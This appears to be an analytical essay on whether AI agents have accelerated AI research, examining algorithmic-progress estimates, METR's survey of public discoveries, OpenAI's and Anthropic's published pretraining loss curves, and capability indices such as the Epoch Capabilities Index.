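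*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and other colleagues, estimates that the compute newer models need to reach the same score falls about sixfold a year, halving every 4.6 months. It measures scores on a single scale that combines many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

The two estimates seem to show algorithmic progress going 1.7 times as fast as before (8/4.6), but the first covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, while benchmark scores also reflect later training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Spread over two years, that change would add a factor of 3.2 a year, more than the 2.1-fold gap between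 2.8 and 6. Reasoning models also use much more compute to answer a question, which an estimate based on training compute leaves out.

Other recent figures are higher still. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, measures how quickly the compute needed to match a new level of capability falls. A commenter objects that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next developer to reach the same level then appears to have made a huge advance, even if its methods are ordinary.

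Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours that companies gain a factor of 10 a year.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Compute needs halve every |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Scores across many benchmarks | 6 times | 4.6 months |
| Catching up with leading models, 2023–2025 | 60 times | 2 months |
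| Rumours about company figures | 10 times | 3.6 months |

None of these estimates uses the same method on comparable models from before and after agents became useful, so none can show that algorithmic progress has accelerated.

### Gains that grow with compute

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every model. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with particular improvements removed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Their effects also overlapped, so together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

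The switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer was different because its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage had reached 352 times at typical 2023 training budgets. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, reduced the compute needed at that scale by a further factor of 3.7.

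Together they account for a gain of about 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 times a year. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 22,000 times over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360 comes from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. The figure of 352 is uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in how quickly the advantage grows becomes a large error at 2023 budgets.

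If this is right, a lab's measured efficiency can rise without any new discoveries. If a lab had adopted the transformer in 2018, stopped all research and bought more chips, its efficiency relative to the LSTM would still have grown every year. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word. As compute grows, the efficiency of these models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

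A rising A is therefore weak evidence that AI-written code is speeding up research, unless compute has stayed level or someone has corrected for its growth. The improvements that worked equally well at every scale seem closest to the tuning and small fixes that agents already do well. They made up only about 12% of the gain. If AI had doubled the pace of those improvements throughout the period, the overall gain would have risen from about 2.1 times a year to about 2.3 times.

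Agents that test ideas only on small models may also miss the most important ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error Chinchilla corrected lasted for years partly because it made little difference until training runs became enormous. An agent could have run thousands of small experiments without noticing the error.

Davidson thinks scale dependence matters much less for the labs' own figures, because he expects labs to compare new methods with those of a few months earlier, not with LSTMs. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a lab trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the lab reports a gain of 3.3 times. But when the lab tries the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, so the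 gain without the growth in compute is 2.5 times.

Davidson calls the difference small, but it can still matter for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. In his example, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter. That would lower an estimated return to research, r, from 1.2 to about 0.9, below the threshold at which progress keeps accelerating. The correction would probably be smaller with comparisons every few months, since compute would have less time to grow between them. Davidson asks labs to publish the data needed to calculate the correction. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and models algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

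### Better data or better models

Data may be a more promising place to look for AI's contribution. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of data from that of model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

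With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, better data improved efficiency by 12.0 times and better models by 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so multiplying the two gains gives a total of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

The 2019 data contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their creators trained classifiers to pick out text that would improve a model's performance.

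This kind of work suits agents well. An agent can write a new filter, train one small model with it and one without, and keep the filter if the scores improve. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could have found many past data improvements by testing them this way. If data is still the main source of progress, faster coding and cheaper experiments could speed up that progress substantially. Inventing a successor to the transformer would probably depend more on ideas and large-scale tests.

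Patel and Han's results can't show that this has already happened, because most of the gains came before agents could do such work. The results also may not apply to frontier models. A small model benefits a lot from carefully selected text because it has little room for useless text, but a large model has far more capacity and may do better with more text of lower average quality.

The comparison probably undervalues model design too. Much of that research made it possible to train larger models without training breaking down or running out of memory. Such an improvement may save little compute in a small model yet be essential in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues judged the contribution of data to be at most threefold and too uncertain to include in their total. The two studies used different measures of performance, so the split between data and model design remains unsettled even for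 past progress.

Labs can also use AI to generate training text, which would improve their models without making any researcher faster. A measure of efficiency would combine this gain with the effect of AI-written code. Patel and Han did not test how well generated text works. If it works poorly, progress in data might slow down, because filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much.

### Discoveries outside the labs

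Because labs keep most of their methods secret, METR looked for acceleration in public records. Its August 2026 survey, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, checks whether the trend changed around January 2026, which METR considers a plausible date for AI's effects to appear. The survey counts all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, so hidden AI use doesn't distort the comparison. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

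The clearest rise was in software vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in all of 2025 | In 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 |

AI's role is well documented for OpenSSL, where METR confirmed that AI found at least 18 of the 39 flaws. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's entries mention AI, so the rise there could also come from people searching harder. In the records with severity ratings, the number of more serious flaws generally rose less than the number of less serious ones. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly than the total, although exploitation can come months or years after discovery.

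In mathematics, monthly submissions of combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July. The number of important results may not have risen with the number of papers, so METR also checked famous lists of open problems. It found three results from 2026 that AI helped produce, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and considered this weak evidence of acceleration.

Improvements to algorithms showed no comparable change. A third party runs 20,000 games on fixed hardware between each new version of the chess program Stockfish and an old version. Better software has added about 50 points a year to Stockfish's Elo rating since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. Only one change is credited to AI, and it made the program 0.6% faster. Improved solutions were most frequent around the start of 2020 in MIPLIB, a public library of difficult optimisation problems.

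Some of the other series could hardly have shown an effect. The Gurobi optimisation software has one major release a year, and METR's data end with the 2025 release, which came before METR's own cutoff date. The record for the Hutter Prize, a text compression contest, has not changed since October 2023. The theoretical limit on the speed of matrix multiplication has changed only slightly since 2010. That leaves Stockfish, MIPLIB and the two speedruns, a small sample for judging all algorithm research.

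A modest speedup might also be hard to see. If AI had made Stockfish's progress 1.3 times as fast since January, the program would have gained about 10 extra Elo points by August, which normal year-to-year variation could hide. A threefold speedup would have added about 70 points and should have been visible.

Money could explain the difference between fields, though some evidence counts against it. Anthropic alone has offered up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and nobody is likely to spend that much on a chess program. But METR points to January 2026 work by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which improved on the best known results for five optimisation problems with a simple model and very little computing. If progress is that cheap, a lack of money can't easily explain why the public series haven't sped up.

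The tasks also differ. A large codebase may contain undiscovered flaws that built up over decades, and finding any of them counts as a success. Stockfish's developers have already found the easy improvements, so an agent has to beat their best version. The labs' own training code is probably more like Stockfish in this respect, although labs regularly change their models and hardware, which creates new inefficiencies to fix.

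Secrecy could hide progress inside the labs, and Anthropic said it made its redactions in METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. But secrecy doesn't explain the results for Stockfish, whose code is public. The survey therefore gives some reason to doubt that current AI speeds up every kind of optimisation, though it may still be speeding up work inside the labs substantially.

### What Kaplan's statement leaves open

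Anthropic has since disclosed a little about its own progress. On December 4, it published its loss curve along with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for this efficiency.

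In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user notes that the limit includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Another points out that "most" doesn't rule out the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, having used more.

The disclosure is useful because outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute. If they thought a model had used three times as much as it did, they also underestimated its efficiency by a factor of three. But the disclosure gives only an upper limit on compute for most models. To calculate a rate of progress, outsiders would need the compute and performance of each model, including older ones.

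Algorithms can also come to account for most of the growth in effective compute without research getting any faster. Ho and colleagues found that physical compute contributed more than algorithms up to 2023, when compute was growing about fourfold a year. If algorithmic efficiency was tripling each year, algorithms supplied about 44% of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. If a lab's training compute then grew only 1.5-fold a year while efficiency kept tripling, the share from algorithms would rise to 73%.

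Even if Anthropic's algorithms are improving faster, AI may not be the main cause. The 10²⁶ figure covers the compute that trained each model, not the experiments that led to it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, a lab that tripled its experimental compute would produce about 1.6 times as much research with the same labour. The effects of AI and compute are hard to separate, since the lab may have bought some of that compute only because AI gave its researchers more experiments to run.

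IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on the same day that capabilities may improve faster as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. This is a forecast, and he did not estimate how much of the progress so far came from AI.

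## Pretraining loss published by OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's loss fell several times faster in 2026 than in the three years before. If AI agents caused that change, it would be strong evidence that they speed up research, because a lab can't lower its loss just by producing more code. But OpenAI had gone a long time without much progress in pretraining, so the faster fall could also be the result of catching up.

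### Predicting the next word

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how researchers score a model's predictions of the next token. They look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Suppose a model gives "like" a probability of 50% and "chocolate" a probability of 25%. The two losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04. A better model that gives them 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.71. A model that was always right and completely certain would have a loss of 0.

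Researchers also call this average the log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes pretraining as building a compressor, which is equivalent to building a predictor. A program that predicts a text well can store it in less space by giving likely tokens short codes. Each token takes about 1.43 bits on average at a loss of 0.99, and about 1.10 bits at a loss of 0.76.

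### How loss falls with compute

When researchers train larger models on more data, loss usually follows a scaling law:

L = L₀ + a × C^(−α)

C is the training compute. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never perfectly predictable. The other term is the gap between the model's loss and L₀, and α determines how quickly that gap closes as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap by the same factor, so the drop in loss gets smaller each time.

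For illustration, suppose that the floor is 0.5, the gap starts at 0.4 and α is 0.1. Ten times as much compute then closes about a fifth of the remaining gap:

| Compute | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.752 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.052 |

Better methods have the same effect as more compute, so the law also works with effective compute. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, loss should fall by slightly less each year. If loss falls faster instead, either effective compute is growing faster than before or the measurement has changed.

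### OpenAI's thirteen models

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained), starting with GPT-3.5. It scored them all on the same code, which came from its own codebase and had been kept out of training. Pachocki wants labs to use loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. Under his proposal, a lab would not go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

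overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
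| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

These differences look small for such large changes in ability. One likely reason is that much of any program, such as closing brackets and repeated names, is easy to predict, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from the harder tokens. But researchers can link a particular loss to a particular ability only in hindsight. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

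Mowshowitz also points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025. The loss fell steadily from GPT-5.3 onward and was much lower by GPT-6.2. An unreleased OpenAI model had an even lower loss.

### METR's two lines

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, plots OpenAI's loss figures against each model's release date and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out the internal model.

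The second line covers about nine months and a handful of models. This kind of fit estimates two slopes, a starting level and the date of the break from at most thirteen points, so one unusual model can change the result considerably. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from about 4 to 10 times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

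The ratio also depends heavily on the slope for the slow years. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026. GPT-4 alone improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, so the first line averages one sharp drop and a long plateau. If the data had started with GPT-4, the earlier slope would have been close to zero and the ratio very large.

OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within a year of each other, so the drop of 0.08 between them is a rate of at least 0.08 a year. The rate in 2026 is therefore at most about twice OpenAI's rate before the plateau. That is still impressive, since the scaling law predicts smaller drops as loss approaches the floor, but it is much less than a factor of seven.

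### Larger runs and two years of research

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that public information largely explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model codenamed Spud followed in about March 2026, and Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and then used its available compute for several larger runs.

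The dates are consistent with this explanation. Spud arrived around the time of METR's February break, and gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five to six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that a lab's largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for more than one scale-up if the runs overlapped. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but considers it the null hypothesis against which other explanations should be tested.

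GPT-4.5 provides some support. Mowshowitz finds that it scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from after the break. So OpenAI had already reached that level of loss in early 2025 by training a larger model, and the first part of the steep fall only brought its main models back to that level. Only the later models, which reached a lower loss, need another explanation.

OpenAI's methods could have kept improving for years while its loss stayed flat. When a lab needs less compute to reach the same loss, it can use the savings to train a smaller model for longer, which makes the model cheaper to run in reinforcement learning and in products. Patel and Han report that frontier models learn from up to 100 times as much data as would be best if the lab cared only about the cost of training. If OpenAI then decided to train larger models again, the earlier gains would have become visible in its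 loss.

Whether ordinary progress is enough depends on the scaling law. The next table shows how much effective compute would have to grow for loss to fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, again assuming a floor of 0.5. The last column divides that growth by 27, the gain from tripling efficiency every year for three years.

| α | Growth in effective compute | Growth still needed from larger runs |
|---|---|---|
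| 0.05 | 9,000 times | 330 times |
| 0.10 | 95 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.15 | 21 times | None |

In the middle case, ordinary efficiency gains and a run three or four times as large as GPT-4's would explain the whole fall in loss. In the first case, OpenAI would have needed either an enormous increase in compute or several extraordinary discoveries in a short time. OpenAI's chart leaves out the compute used for each model, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with compute on the horizontal axis. That plot would probably do more than any other disclosure to show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

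### Did AI research cause the break?

The timing makes it hard to credit AI help for the start of the steep fall. OpenAI must have chosen the methods for a model released in February or March 2026 before the main training run began, probably in the autumn of 2025 or earlier. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that better algorithms take three to six months longer to have a visible effect through pretraining than through later training. METR's follow-up trial, which was under way in the autumn of 2025, found no clear gain for either of its groups of developers. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours than people worked.

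AI help alone also can't easily explain the size of the break. If OpenAI's researchers had an uplift of 4, they would produce about 2.1 times as much research, using the weights Kwa took from Greenblatt. Efficiency might then improve about twice as fast, at least for a while. Loss would fall less than twice as fast unless training runs grew too, because it also depends on their size.

AI is a more plausible cause of the later improvements. OpenAI has credited Codex with helping to generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after agents had become much more capable. Pachocki thinks there could be an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says he expects AI to contribute to those advances, but this is a forecast.

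The next few models should help distinguish between the two explanations. If OpenAI is catching up, the fall in loss should slow once it has applied its accumulated research and used its spare compute. If agents are the main cause, the fall should stay steep or get steeper as they improve. OpenAI would have to publish its compute for a continued steep fall to be good evidence for agents, because a lab can also keep loss falling by spending more on compute.

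### Data, tokenisers and the test set

OpenAI's test set is all code, and labs have emphasized code more as they have built coding agents. A model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's codebase better even if it predicted other text no better. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the dull but useful things that labs adjust. Patel and Han avoided using loss to compare models trained on different data, because a model has an advantage on a test set that resembles its training text.

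Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this explanation. He measured the loss of 19 models with downloadable weights on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results were strongly correlated. But each was an average over three datasets, and results on individual datasets agreed less well. OpenAI used text from a single codebase, so a bias towards its own style of code remains possible.

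Better data is also a real improvement in training if it makes models more useful, and agents can help find it. An improvement in data could therefore be a result of AI research rather than an alternative to it. But data that helps mainly on this one test would undermine the evidence.

The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, may cause another distortion. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older one than GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for the change. If the old tokeniser splits a program into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token, the total loss is 910. If a new tokeniser needs only 900 tokens, a model that predicts the program equally well has an average loss of 1.01, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens.

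An uncorrected change like this would have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the plateau look flatter and METR's ratio too large. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so that change can't have caused a break in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the graph could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Random error from a small set probably isn't enough to explain the break, because every model was tested on the same text and much of that error would affect them all alike. The greater risk is that the set is unrepresentative and gives too much weight to whatever the newest models do best. OpenAI could check this by publishing the same models' losses on several other kinds of text.

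### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR then updated its analysis, noting that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

This suggests that OpenAI's break is so large mainly because the company was catching up. Anthropic's staff were already reporting large gains from AI in early 2026, so if AI help were the main cause, Anthropic's curve should have a break at least as clear as OpenAI's. Instead, Anthropic, which had kept improving its pretraining, shows the smaller change. AI may still explain some of the acceleration at both companies, but so may larger budgets for training and experiments.

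The two companies' loss values can't be compared directly because they come from different datasets, and some text is much easier to predict than other text. The same model might have a loss of 0.8 on tidy code and 2 on newspaper articles. Different tokenisers also change the average loss. The slopes can't be compared directly either, since a drop of 0.1 may be a large improvement on one dataset and a modest one on another. For now, it makes more sense to compare each lab's models with its own earlier ones.

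Ivanov corrected for tokenisers when he measured his 19 models, and he used recent text that none of them could have seen in training. Labs could allow a fairer comparison by agreeing to score their base models in the same way on a shared collection of new text, without giving anyone access to the models or to private code.

Publishing loss as part of a pacing agreement could also make it less reliable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable even though its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. A lab that wanted to keep its reported loss above some limit might find subtler ways to make a good model look worse.

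### What loss misses

Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly increased capability at Anthropic but barely changed loss.

Pretraining loss doesn't capture improvements from later training. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. The best models have recently gained about 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a 22-point difference equals about sixteen months of progress. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

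Ivanov estimated how much models improve at a fixed loss by fitting their scores on the same index to the base model's loss and the finished model's release date. At the same loss, scores rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. This suggests that about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) would have happened without any reduction in loss. He is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude, and it might not hold if a limit on loss led labs to put all their effort into later training.

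Loss can therefore understate or overstate progress. OpenAI made rapid progress in the years when its loss was flat, and the steep fall in 2026 doesn't by itself show that its finished models improved any faster than before.

### Why the capability indices show no break

According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's Capability Index shows a break that matches the one in OpenAI's loss. METR would have expected one, because a base model's loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR published a note with a possible explanation.

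They suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example by working through a problem before answering. Loss measures how well a base model predicts one token at a time, and reasoning at length doesn't lower it. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model's benchmark scores can rise because it reasons better, even if its loss barely changes. They think OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on predicting single tokens well and how much on using many tokens well.

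Suppose better reasoning adds 14 points to OpenAI's best score in one year and better pretraining adds 2. The next year, reasoning adds 7 and pretraining adds 9. Pretraining's contribution has more than quadrupled, but the total is 16 points in both years, so the index shows no break.

The first half of this story has good support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. Reasoning models apparently drove it, and they arrived in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. The second half requires gains from reasoning to have slowed just as pretraining improved, which would be quite a coincidence unless OpenAI moved researchers and compute from reasoning to pretraining.

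METR says its notes are unfinished research that gets less review than its reports and doesn't necessarily represent its view. But this explanation can be tested. If it is right, OpenAI's 2026 models should improve more sharply on questions they have to answer immediately, without reasoning first, than they do on the two indices. If they don't, the fall in loss on OpenAI's code may have mattered less for general ability than it seems.

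## Whether model capabilities are improving faster

Lower pretraining loss matters here only if it leads to more capable finished models, and capability is usually measured with benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which scores flatten even if the models keep improving. It designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to track progress over longer periods.

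### How the index turns scores into points

The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It assumes that scores on each one rise with capability along an S-shaped curve:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates these quantities together by finding the values that best fit the results it has.

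Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a new one has a difficulty of 150, and a is 0.2 for both:

| Model | Capability | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 130 | 50% | 2% |
| Middle | 140 | 88% | 12% |
| Late | 160 | Over 99% | 88% |

Neither benchmark is very useful for comparing the early model with the late one, because on each benchmark one of those two models scores close to 0% or 100%. But the middle model scores well between those extremes on both, so its results can be used to link the benchmarks and put all three models on one scale.

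The ECI's zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, at 150. A slope of 15 points a year means that the best available model improves each year by three quarters of the difference between those two models. On a benchmark like those in the example, a gain of 15 points would raise a score of 10% to 69%, while a gain of 8 points would raise it to 35%.

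### The faster pace since 2024

Epoch AI took the best score available at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet. The best fit has progress nearly doubling in speed in April 2024:

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
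| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The intervals are so wide because only 17 models set a new record in those four years. Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one. Epoch AI corrected for this by penalizing complexity, but didn't test whether a smooth curve would fit better.

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions were from the actual scores over the next six months. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. This is a harder test than fitting all the data at once, because a very flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still forecast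 badly.

Epoch AI applied this test to four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models have to submit working code. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The test hides future scores, but the choice to give reasoning models their own line still relied on hindsight, because nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have known to do so.

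WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. Still, the three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

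### What the timing implies

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Anthropic didn't release Claude Code until five months later, so the researchers who developed the o1 models had little help from agents. A new training method and more compute, both for reinforcement learning and for each answer, explain the 2024 acceleration much better than agents do.

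The estimated break in April comes before o1's release. But the fit uses two lines that have to meet, which can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump with o1 may have made the estimated break too early.

So the pace of progress can nearly double for reasons largely unrelated to AI doing research. Before attributing a later acceleration to AI, we would want to see the trend break upward some time after agents became capable, since new methods take time to reach a finished model. Epoch AI's data to September 2026 show no such break. The best reasoning models have improved along a straight line at about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 (August 2025) and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). By late August the trend implied a score of about 165, but the record was still 162.5, near the bottom of Epoch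 AI's 90% prediction range.

AI could be contributing even if the pace of progress is steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without it. Anthropic wrote in September that its use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". That may be right, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

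We would also need to correct for growth in compute and staff, and the labs publish too little about either to do so.

Finally, labs that get more out of agents should speed up more than labs that get less. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough comparison:

| Lab | Best score by end of November 2025 | Best score by end of August 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 |
| OpenAI | 150.3 | 161.7 | 11.4 |
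| Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 157.1 | 4.1 |

This looks like what we would expect if agents mattered, since Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own research, but the comparison depends heavily on its start and end dates. Google had just released a major model in November, and the data end before Gemini 4. Starting in mid-December, after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, would cut OpenAI's gain to 6.6 points. The three labs also don't publish comparable figures for how much they use agents.

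### The bend in Anthropic's own scores

Anthropic did find a break in 2026, using its own version of the index. That version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The slope for Anthropic's recent record-setting models was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the slope for earlier ones, depending on which of three models Anthropic chose as the breakpoint.

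The range is wide partly because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, which left its score uncertain. Anthropic also warns that another reasonable set of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

Anthropic's safety policy requires it to consider whether AI has caused a "dramatic acceleration", which the company interprets as two years of progress in one. It concluded that the bend was not a doubling caused by AI. Its most direct evidence comes from interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify. They said they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic keeps the details secret. The people interviewed may also have underrated the help they got.

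Anthropic also followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first appeared, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. This is useful evidence about Mythos Preview but little evidence about the bend, since, as Anthropic points out, the models that helped build Mythos Preview came earlier.

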